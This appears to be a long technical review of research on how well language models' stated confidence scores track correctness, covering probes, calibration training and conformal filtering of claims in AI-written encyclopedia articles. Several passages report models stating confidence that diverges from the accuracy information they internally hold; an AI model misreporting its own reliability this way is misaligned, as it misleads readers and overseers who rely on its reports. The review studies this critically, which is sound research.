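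Calibration errors are much larger on harder questions. On the August 2025 leaderboard of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 expert questions, they ranged from 34 to 89 percentage points. The most accurate model got 25.3% right and had an error of 50. These errors are partly due to how the questions were chosen, since contributors generally had to submit questions that several leading models had failed. If someone keeps only the questions a model gets wrong, all the answers it gave with 70% confidence will be wrong, even if 70% of such answers were right before the selection.

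*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of confidence in seven open models that judged whether students' answers met a given requirement. The confidence scores that the models stated, from 1 to 10, had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among five attempts and 0.235 for word probabilities.

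Stated confidence seems to have been better calibrated than agreement mainly because it was less extreme. All five attempts agreed in 89.5% of cases, so the average agreement score was about 0.97, but the models were right only about 74% of the time. That gap of about 0.23 is almost exactly the expected calibration error (ECE) that the study reports for agreement.

None of the three methods was good at identifying errors. Stated confidence was the best calibrated, but its average AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.64. With stated confidence from the larger models, a school that accepted a 10% error rate could have automatically graded 31% of the answers in one science dataset, but only 4% in chemistry.

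### A model's own answers

A model that scores its own links is judging something it has just written. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this matters. They showed six open models each of the four options for multiple-choice questions in turn, either as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

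The models were more confident in the same answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 18 points for stated percentages, 16 points for the probability of "true", and 27 points on a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied a lot between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and under two in Llama 3.1 70B.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for a confidence score. This lowered the calibration error in nearly every case, but three quarters of the options in the test were wrong by design, so anything that lowered the scores would have helped. The method might help less with a model that is right 80% of the time. Evidence that it lowers scores more for wrong answers than for right ones would be a better reason to try it.

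After the models were trained to follow instructions, the average ECE of their word probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.22 on the same questions. Their stated percentages were also less well calibrated after this training, so asking a model for a number doesn't restore the calibration it lost.

A small model's stated confidence can be almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions. It got 57.2% right but gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions, and its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.554 for predicting correctness. A simple program trained on the numbers inside the model reached about 0.80, so the model had useful information about its errors that its stated confidence barely reflected.

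### What the number measures

These results could mean that stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, too high but still usable after some adjustment. They could also mean that it mainly measures something else, in which case adjusting the scale would never be enough.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues for the second reading from a two-phase experiment. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, by showing the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain, by saying "I don't know". The model didn't learn about this choice until after it had rated its confidence.

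Kumaran then measured how well the rating predicted each outcome:

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

The gap for stated confidence averaged 0.16 across eight models and four sets of questions, though it might be expected to be near zero if the rating reflected only correctness. Word probabilities had no reliable gap. In the four models that don't reason before answering, word probabilities were also better at identifying correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

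Kumaran acknowledges that a rating could predict abstention better than it predicts correctness and still be a genuine estimate of correctness. If the estimate were noisy and the model abstained whenever the rating fell below 60%, the rating would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only moderately.

Kumaran removed the part of the confidence rating that word probabilities could explain. If two answers had the same word probability but were rated 95% and 80%, for example, the 15-point difference would remain. The four non-reasoning models were more likely to commit to answers with a higher remainder (median AUROC 0.64), but those answers were no more likely to be right (0.49).

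Kumaran takes this as evidence that the rating contains a separate signal of readiness to commit. Noise could also explain it, and more simply. If the model acts on a noisy estimate, the errors in that estimate will affect its decision too. The remainder would then predict commitment and not correctness, as Kumaran found. Kumaran expects the remainder of a noisy estimate to predict neither, but this is true only if the noise affects the written number and not the decision.

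In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained two probes, simple formulas that weight the model's internal numbers to predict an outcome. Right after the model answered, and before it was told about the second phase, one probe predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while the other predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran also shifted the internal numbers in a direction linked to low stated confidence, after removing what that direction shared with word probabilities, and the model abstained more often. So something inside the model links its confidence to its later behavior. It could be a state of commitment or a poor estimate of correctness that controls what the model does, and the experiment can't easily separate the two.

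For an encyclopedia, the choice of name makes little difference, because a high score can mean only that the model will keep asserting a statement, whether or not it is true. A model that has just written, falsely, that Bush was the son of a sea captain from Searsport might well keep asserting that the captain came from Searsport.

Stated confidence still predicted correctness better than chance. In reasoning models, it was a better predictor than word probabilities in four of seven comparisons, perhaps because a reasoning model has mostly determined its answer before it writes the final word.

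In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the same split in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right, and trained a probe to predict that rate from the model's internal activations. In a separate prompt, the model rated its confidence without answering, and a second probe predicted the rating. Both probes worked fairly well.

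Each probe is a list of weights that defines a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe stayed below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it writes a score.

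When the model had to solve a problem and rate itself in the same reply, the two directions became opposed. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". Using a different method to find the directions, they measured a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model only rated itself, and as low as −0.63 when it did both.

These cosines are weaker evidence than they look. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions have a cosine near zero, and two probes with unrelated weights can still make similar predictions if their inputs are correlated. If answering and rating together reversed the relationship, scores written along with an answer should also be misleading. Tian and colleagues did not find this in ChatGPT. On trivia, its ECE was 0.068 when it gave the answer and the score together, and 0.131 when it gave the score in a second step.

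Miao and Ungar's practical result is more convincing. They read the accuracy estimate from inside the model and shifted the stated score toward it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Along with Cacioli's probes, this suggests that much of the problem is that the stated score doesn't fully reflect the information in the model. On the evidence so far, stated confidence is a usable but weak estimate of correctness, and rescaling it can't recover the missing information.

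### Training models to report honest scores

If the information is there, training might teach a model to report it. One method, called RLCR, rewards both a correct answer and an honest score:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The part after the minus sign is the answer's Brier score, so the best policy is to state the true chance of being right.

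In practice, a model may never find that policy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why in a paper from September 2026. Before this training, three open reasoning models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a score below 0.5. The training works by having the model write answers and then reinforcing whatever earned more than average. The push on any particular score is:

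push = how often the model writes the score × (its average reward − the overall average reward)

If a model writes a confidence score of 0.30 only once in a thousand answers, training hardly affects that score, even when it would be the right one. Instead, the model shifts between a few high scores until its average confidence is about right. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

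Their remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole scale. They draw 50 answers to each training question. Each answer's target score is the average of the share of the 50 that are right and the answer's own mark, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, each correct answer gets a target of 0.70 and each wrong one gets 0.20. They then select equal numbers of examples for every target, so that low scores are as common as high ones. The model learns the scores on its wrong answers but not to imitate the reasoning in them.

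The table shows Qwen3-8B's results. All the training used mathematics problems, and the general tests include two sets of trivia and encyclopedia-style questions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
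| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Wang and colleagues say that AUROC did not rise while they trained the model with RLCR, but their own test results show a gain of more than ten points in mathematics and a much smaller one on general questions. The best version has an AUROC of 0.713 on general questions, about the level at which Yona and colleagues' simulated model had to withhold half its correct answers.

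Cacioli encountered a simpler form of the same problem. Cacioli preregistered a plan to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how often it answered a question correctly in ten attempts. To avoid training the model on false answers, Cacioli kept only the questions where its most common answer was correct. Almost every remaining target was 95%, so the model could match nearly all of them by always writing 95%, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

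In an unplanned second attempt, Cacioli put the other questions back, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled scores stayed at chance. But the successful model gave only two confidence scores, 5% and 95%. It was right on 77% of the answers it scored 95% and on 22% of those it scored 5%. The scores were therefore useful for sorting answers but still too extreme. The model's accuracy on trivia questions also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

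### From answers to articles

Of the questions used in this research, trivia questions are the most similar to encyclopedia content. "Where was Vannevar Bush born?" could be a trivia question, and an article about him would include the answer. Tian and colleagues' good results for GPT-4 on trivia are therefore encouraging for articles on famous subjects. Models are less accurate on obscure subjects, and the evidence from hard questions suggests that their stated confidence won't fall nearly as far as their accuracy.

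The tendency toward high scores probably extends to link confidence. In the grading study, 86% of the stated scores and word probabilities were above 0.8, so LLMpedia's cutoff of 0.75 might remove few links even if its prompt defined lower scores.

The remedies suit articles less well. A model answering a question can offer four possible birthplaces, but an article has to name one. A separate call could present an article's claims as another writer's and ask for a score on each. This would combine Xiong and colleagues' advice to judge an answer in a new conversation with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' technique of changing its apparent author, and would add roughly one call per article. Neither study tried it on long text.

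Training is harder to transfer because RLCR requires a label for whether each answer is right. Mathematics problems have answer keys, but LLMpedia's fact-checker couldn't settle 30.5% of the claims in its main audit. Counting those claims as wrong would teach the model to give low scores to true but obscure facts. Leaving them out would mean the model learned mainly from facts that Wikipedia already covers.

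In all these studies, the score was meant to be the chance that an answer was correct, while LLMpedia's link scores are about relevance. Even if confidence scores tracked correctness perfectly on trivia, that wouldn't show that a sentence with a high-scoring link is true.

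## Confidence attached to sentences and claims in long text

A trivia answer is either right or wrong, so one confidence score is enough, but an article mixes true and false claims. A score of 0.80 for the whole page might be accurate because 80% of its claims are true, but a reader wouldn't know which ones to check.

Scoring each sentence only partly solves this. "Bush was born in 1890 in Searsport" contains one true fact and one false one. A score for the share of true facts should be about 0.50, while a score for the chance that the whole sentence is true should be near zero. Scoring atomic claims avoids this ambiguity, but a person or another model has to split the text into claims first.

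Claims in the same article also depend on one another, as with Searsport and the sea captain. Zhao and colleagues found that a planted error in the first sentence of a biography left the rest no less accurate, although accuracy in the sentence right after the error fell from 92.0% to 91.5%. They also measured how errors cluster by marking each fact 0 if it was supported and 1 if it wasn't, then correlating each mark with later ones. The correlation between neighboring facts was only about 0.1, and they found no reliable correlation between facts further apart.

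Errors therefore seem to spread less than one might fear. But the planted error in the example moved Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day, and few later claims would depend on that difference. A wrong hometown might lead to more errors.

### Whole answers and single claims

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven open models on biographies and other long answers. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. The study averaged the confidence scores of each answer's claims and compared that average with the share of claims that were correct. Calibration was generally worse for single claims than for whole answers.

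Averaging explains at least part of the difference. Suppose an article has 20 claims. The model scores ten of them 0.90 and ten 0.50, and seven in each group are true. The average score is 0.70 and 70% of the claims are true, so the article looks perfectly calibrated, even though the score in each group is off by 0.20.

The study also compared Brier scores at the two levels, but this comparison is less informative. Each claim is scored as either correct or incorrect, while a whole answer can be scored as 70% correct, so even perfectly calibrated probabilities leave large squared differences for claims.

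The next table shows the results of two methods for scoring claims in biographies. In one, the model rated each claim from 0 to 10. In the other, the score was the share of the model's additional answers that supported the claim.

| Model | ECE, rating | AUROC, rating | ECE, agreement | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.268 | 0.711 | 0.100 | 0.831 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.106 | 0.732 | 0.100 | 0.825 |
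| Qwen2 7B | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.109 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.114 | 0.716 | 0.112 | 0.834 |

The larger models' ratings were much better calibrated, but only somewhat better at separating true claims from false ones. Agreement separated them clearly better on biographies, but on subjects that people had mentioned to chatbots, Llama 3 70B's ratings had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.783 for agreement. Combining the two methods worked best. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, the best combination lowered the ECE to 0.041 and raised the AUROC to 0.852.

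Ratings fell toward the end of an answer, as they should if later facts are less accurate, which Min and colleagues found. Agreement scores were instead lowest in the middle. The study's explanation is that answers tend to open and close with general statements that recur from one answer to the next, such as that someone made a significant impact in their field. Agreement therefore favors vague sentences over specific ones, which is a drawback in an encyclopedia.

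### From trivia questions to biographies

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested stated confidence on short answers and biographies, without any training. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and dropped one about the disputed origin of French fries.

| Source of the score | DeepSeek: ECE | DeepSeek: AUROC | Sonnet: ECE | Sonnet: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
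| Stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Stated in a second call | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

These AUROCs for stated confidence are far higher than most in the earlier studies of short answers. Newer models may be better at stating their confidence. But DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so each error accounts for more than a tenth of the result.

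Errors in the answer key also greatly affected measured calibration. The key initially marked four of DeepSeek's correct answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong. For example, it listed ten Grand Slam titles for Jimmy Connors, when the generated answer of eight was right. Correcting these errors made the models look better calibrated, because a confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. However, Meyer and colleagues checked only the answers marked wrong, so they could have missed wrong answers marked correct.

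Agreement did badly because the models repeated their mistakes. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three additional answers matched the original wrong answer.

Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and reworded the question about confidence. In one version, they asked for the chance that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. In another, they asked for the chance that it was incorrect and subtracted that from one. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and the scores of 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If link scores are equally unstable, rewording the question could move about three to six of the 71 links in a typical LLMpedia article across a threshold.

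For the biographies, DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave each claim a confidence score. Sonnet checked the claims against Wikipedia without seeing the scores. It labeled 20 claims as contradicted, but a manual review changed 15 of those labels. The final count was 83 supported claims, five contradicted and 12 that the evidence couldn't settle.

Mean confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the five contradicted ones, with an AUROC of 0.884. A contradicted claim with the average score would therefore have passed LLMpedia's cutoff of 0.75. One of the five scored at least 0.90.

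Five false claims are too few for a firm conclusion. If Sonnet had wrongly labeled one false claim as supported, and that claim had the highest score of all, correcting the label would lower the AUROC from 0.884 to about 0.74. The manual review would have missed this error because it covered only claims labeled as contradicted. The biographies were also only five claims long, so DeepSeek could fill them with its highest-confidence facts, which would be much harder in a full article.

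### Training a model to tag its sentences

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to write a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model also gives each sentence a score from 0 to 10, so a sentence that is half right can get a 5. The reward depends on how well the two scores match:

reward = λ × average over sentences of [1 + (f × ln c + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)) ÷ R]

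Here f is the fact-checker's score and c is the model's own, both divided by ten. λ and R are constants, which the published code sets to 10 and about 6.91. For a completely false sentence, f is 0, so only the second logarithm counts:

Tagged 9: 10 × (1 + ln 0.1 ÷ 6.91) ≈ 6.7

Tagged 2: 10 × (1 + ln 0.8 ÷ 6.91) ≈ 9.7

The code then raises these numbers to the power of 1.5 to widen the gap, which gives 17.2 and 30.1. A false sentence tagged 9 still gets a positive reward, but as with RLCR, an answer's reward matters only relative to the average. Tagging the same sentence 10 gives a reward of about −31.6, because the logarithmic penalty for complete certainty is very large.

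The model gets the highest average reward when its tag matches the sentence's chance of being true. If that chance is 70%, a tag of 7 earns about 27.6 on average, a tag of 9 earns 26.8, and a tag of 10 earns only 12.6. The code adds a bonus of at most 1.5 for true sentences, so the training mainly teaches the model to label its errors. The accuracy of its text stayed about the same.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a second training method without this reward. They gave the model pairs of answers with identical sentences, one with the fact-checker's scores and one with random wrong scores, and trained it to prefer the first.

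They tested the models in two ways. In the free test, the model wrote an answer and tagged it as it went. In the fixed-text test, it tagged sentences that were already written, so every method judged the same text. These are Llama's results on biographies. The rank correlation is 1 if truer sentences always get higher scores and 0 if there is no relationship.

| Method | ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
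| Prompting for a score | 0.253 | 0.108 |
| Repeated sampling (LUQ) | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| Supervised training, fixed text | 0.258 | 0.560 |
| Logarithmic reward, fixed text | 0.042 | 0.647 |
| Preference pairs, fixed text | 0.073 | 0.656 |
| Logarithmic reward, free text | 0.111 | 0.687 |
| Preference pairs, free text | 0.061 | 0.674 |

The gain over prompting is very large, though prompting may have done unusually badly here. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, the same Llama model's ratings of single claims had an AUROC of 0.711 on biographies.

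The trained model is much better calibrated than repeated sampling but ranks sentences only slightly better. Rescaling the sampling scores might have closed much of the calibration gap. The trained model's stronger advantage is speed. It writes its scores along with the text, and on one test set the whole process was 20 times faster. That would make sentence scores practical for an encyclopedia the size of LLMpedia.

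Supervised training, in which the model imitates examples with correct scores, worked less well. Zhang and colleagues compared how the models ranked possible scores for a false sentence about a program called MiniGPT4. The model trained with the reward ranked 2 first, followed by 3, 4 and 5. The supervised model ranked 0 first and 10 second, as if it had learned which symbols can be scores but not that they form a scale.

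Earlier scores also influence later ones. When the trained model couldn't see the scores it had given to previous sentences, its rank correlation on another test set fell from 0.570 to 0.430. Zhang and colleagues think the earlier scores help the model focus on the current sentence. But the model had been trained on text that contained scores, so it may have done worse because the format was unfamiliar.

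The fact-checker, GPT-4o, seems reliable enough for the tests. On 312 sentences, its scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of two human annotators' scores, and the two annotators' scores correlated at 0.91 with each other. Training with the logarithmic reward used a weaker checker, a frozen copy of the model being trained, with evidence to read.

### Dropping weak claims before writing

LoVEC leaves false sentences in the text with low scores next to them. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes CURE, a system that can remove false claims before the reader sees them. The model reasons about the subject, then lists separate claims, each with a confidence score. For instance, it might give a claim 0.3 if it can't confirm the date. A program drops the claims below a threshold, and the model writes the answer from the rest, with their scores attached.

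The training has three stages. The first teaches the model to write relevant claims that someone could check. The second works on the scores, using pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence. The third rewards correct claims, and it leaves the scores alone:

reward = sum over claims of (z − 0.6)

Here z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one. A correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being correct. Unlike the exam-style grading that Kalai and colleagues criticize, this reward favors leaving out claims below that threshold.

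With CURE, the share of correct claims from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 45.7% to 65.9% in biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a set of questions on many topics. Some of this increase could come from how the study counted claims, since CURE lists its own claims while a separate program extracted them from the other systems' text. Liu and Wang also measured how many of the expected facts the answers contained, and report that CURE stayed competitive with the original model on this measure.

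The confidence scores improved less consistently. AUROC rose from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact but fell from 0.691 to 0.676 on biographies, where ECE also got worse, from 0.124 to 0.189. On biographies, then, CURE's stated scores were no better than those already available from the original model's word probabilities. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good calibration there to its low scores for all claims, which suit a test where more than half its claims are wrong. That can't explain its slightly higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on the general level of the scores.

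When accuracy and confidence were trained together, with a reward that included the Brier score, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. As the model's claims became more accurate, giving every claim a high score became an easy way to earn the reward. The training also compared whole answers containing different claims, so differences in accuracy obscured differences in the quality of the confidence scores.

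Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of training for LoVEC and got well-calibrated scores, but their reward was based almost entirely on confidence, while the combined reward also gave heavy weight to accuracy. Both teams succeeded with pairs of answers that differ only in their scores, which is probably the safer method.

### Scoring claims without training

Abbasli and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, describe a method for models that nobody outside the company can train. GPT-4o mini splits an answer into claims of up to 15 words. The method then scores each claim:

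confidence = α × agreement + (1 − α) × verification

Verification is a score from a model that judges the claim. Tests on held-out questions determine α, and a final step rescales the scores.

For GPT-4o on trivia, the score was nearly perfectly calibrated (ECE 0.006). But α was 1, so the score came from agreement alone, without the verification score. It was worse at identifying errors (AUROC 0.623) than the plain probability of the answer's words (AUROC 0.765), which was less well calibrated (ECE 0.090).

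On questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, the ECE rose to 0.412. GPT-4o confidently stated claims that followed from a false assumption in the question, and the method's scores reflected that confidence. A method in which a second model cross-examines the first did much better, with an ECE of 0.112. Compulsory headings can also contain false assumptions, so false claims under them might get high scores too.

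The answers in these tests contained about four claims each, so the results may not hold for full articles. The method would certainly cost more for full articles, because it calls a model once per claim. At FActScore's density of facts, an average GPT-5-mini article would need about 200 extra calls.

### What a filter can guarantee

A simple threshold drops every claim that scores below, say, 0.80. It promises nothing about the claims that remain, because the scores may be too high. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that chooses the threshold from checked examples, and it does come with a guarantee. For generated articles, it works like this:

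1. Take N articles and check every claim in them.
2. In each article, find the highest score on any false claim. A cutoff at that level would have removed all of the article's errors.
3. Sort these N scores from lowest to highest and take the kth one as the cutoff, where k is (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the acceptable failure rate.
4. In every new article, keep only the claims that score above the cutoff.

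With 99 checked articles and a failure rate of 20%, k is 80. Nobody may know which false claim in a new article has the highest score, but if the article is like the other 99, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. In 80 of those places, the cutoff removes all of the article's false claims.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, prove this form of the guarantee:

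1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is correct) < 1 − α + 1 ÷ (N + 1)

The guarantee doesn't depend on good scores. If the scores are useless, the method still works, but it has to remove nearly everything.

The guarantee requires the new articles to be exchangeable with the checked ones, meaning that their order carries no information, as if they had all been shuffled together. LLMpedia's true rate falls steeply between hop 1 and hop 6, so a cutoff chosen from articles at hop 1 would come with no guarantee for those at hop 6. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on text written from sources and found that the guarantee failed when the new material differed from the checked examples or contained distracting information.

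What counts as "correct" also depends on the checker. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels, which matched human judgments fairly well in a sample of 40 claims. Applying the method to LLMpedia would require a rule for unverifiable claims. The filter would be far stricter if they all counted as false, while counting them all as true would make the guarantee almost meaningless.

The guarantee covers only the list of remaining claims. In Chen and colleagues' system, a language model then combines these claims into a paragraph and could introduce a new error.

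### How much true text is lost

Rubashevskii and colleagues generated 300 texts in each of eight categories, including biographies, cities and books. With a target of 80%, the standard filter removed 82.2% of Mistral 7B's correct claims and 81.3% of Gemma 3 12B's. About four or five claims per text remained.

The target is hard to meet because a single false claim counts as a failure for the whole text. If each remaining claim has a 95% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, then:

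0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

So a text can keep four such claims and meet the 80% target, but not five. Even if each claim is 98% reliable, the limit is 11. An encyclopedia article with 100 claims could meet the target only if nearly every claim were almost certain. A different, more realistic guarantee would limit the share of false claims.

An empty text contains no errors and so counts as a success. Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting how often any text remains after filtering, and how accurate that text is. They found that strict targets often left outputs that were empty or contained nothing useful. A filter also can't correct errors, so it could delete Searsport from Bush's biography but not replace it with Everett.

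Stated confidence is also a problem because models use few different scores. Suppose a model never goes above 0.95, and more than 20% of the checked articles contain a false claim with that score. The cutoff for an 80% target would then be 0.95, and since no claim scores higher, the filter would delete every claim in every article. The scores in Rubashevskii and colleagues' tests came from word probabilities, which vary much more finely. With better scores, the filter would delete less. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether a source supports a claim did at least as well as language models asked for a confidence score, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But those models need a source, so they can't help when an article is written entirely from memory.

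### Who loses when a program filters the text

The guarantee is an average over all texts, and it can hide large differences between subjects. With one cutoff for everything and a target of 80%, Gemma's texts on movies were free of errors 87.7% of the time, but its texts on artworks only 65.1% of the time. Rubashevskii and colleagues' adaptive method estimates from the prompt how strict the cutoff needs to be. It brought the categories much closer together:

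| Category | Free of errors, one cutoff | Free of errors, adaptive | Claims removed, one cutoff | Claims removed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 88.6% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 80.6% |
| Inventions | 86.1% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% | 80.6% |

Texts on artworks became as reliable as the others, but they lost even more of their content.

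Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found the same problem in biographies. They grouped people by characteristics such as sex. Standard methods for calibration and conformal filtering worked well over the whole set but poorly within some groups. One remedy is to repeatedly find the group with the largest error, weighted by group size, and adjust its scores or cutoff. This improved results both within groups and overall. But it requires checked examples from every group, and these are hardest to get for obscure subjects.

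Obscure subjects would lose text even if the scores were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to each of 100 claims about famous people and 0.70 to each of 100 claims about small villages, and both numbers are accurate. Removing claims that score below 0.80 would make the encyclopedia more accurate on average. But it would remove every claim about the villages, including the 70 true ones, while keeping the five false claims about famous people.

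Meyer and colleagues warn against using low confidence to suppress information about underrepresented groups, and recommend using the scores to decide what to check first. In the example, volunteers would start with the villages, where they would find far more errors per hour, and the true claims would remain. Checking claims takes much more work than deleting them, and a million articles would contain more doubtful claims than any group of volunteers could check.

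### Scores that readers can see

CURE prints its scores next to the claims, which Liu and Wang expect to make the text more transparent. Meyer and colleagues worry that people may trust a precise number too much, even when the scores are well calibrated overall. None of these studies tested either view on readers.

If every claim on a page has the same well-calibrated score, readers still can't tell which ones are false. A reader who sees 0.95 next to Searsport has less reason to look it up than a reader who sees no number. Two decimal places also suggest a precision that the scores don't have, since rewording the question changed them by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. A plain mark on the least certain claims would be less misleading, though readers might then assume that someone had checked the others.

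An experiment could settle much of this. Two groups would fact-check the same articles in a limited time, one with confidence scores and one without. If the group with scores found fewer of the errors in high-scoring claims, showing the scores would help overall only if that group found enough extra errors in low-scoring claims to make up for it.
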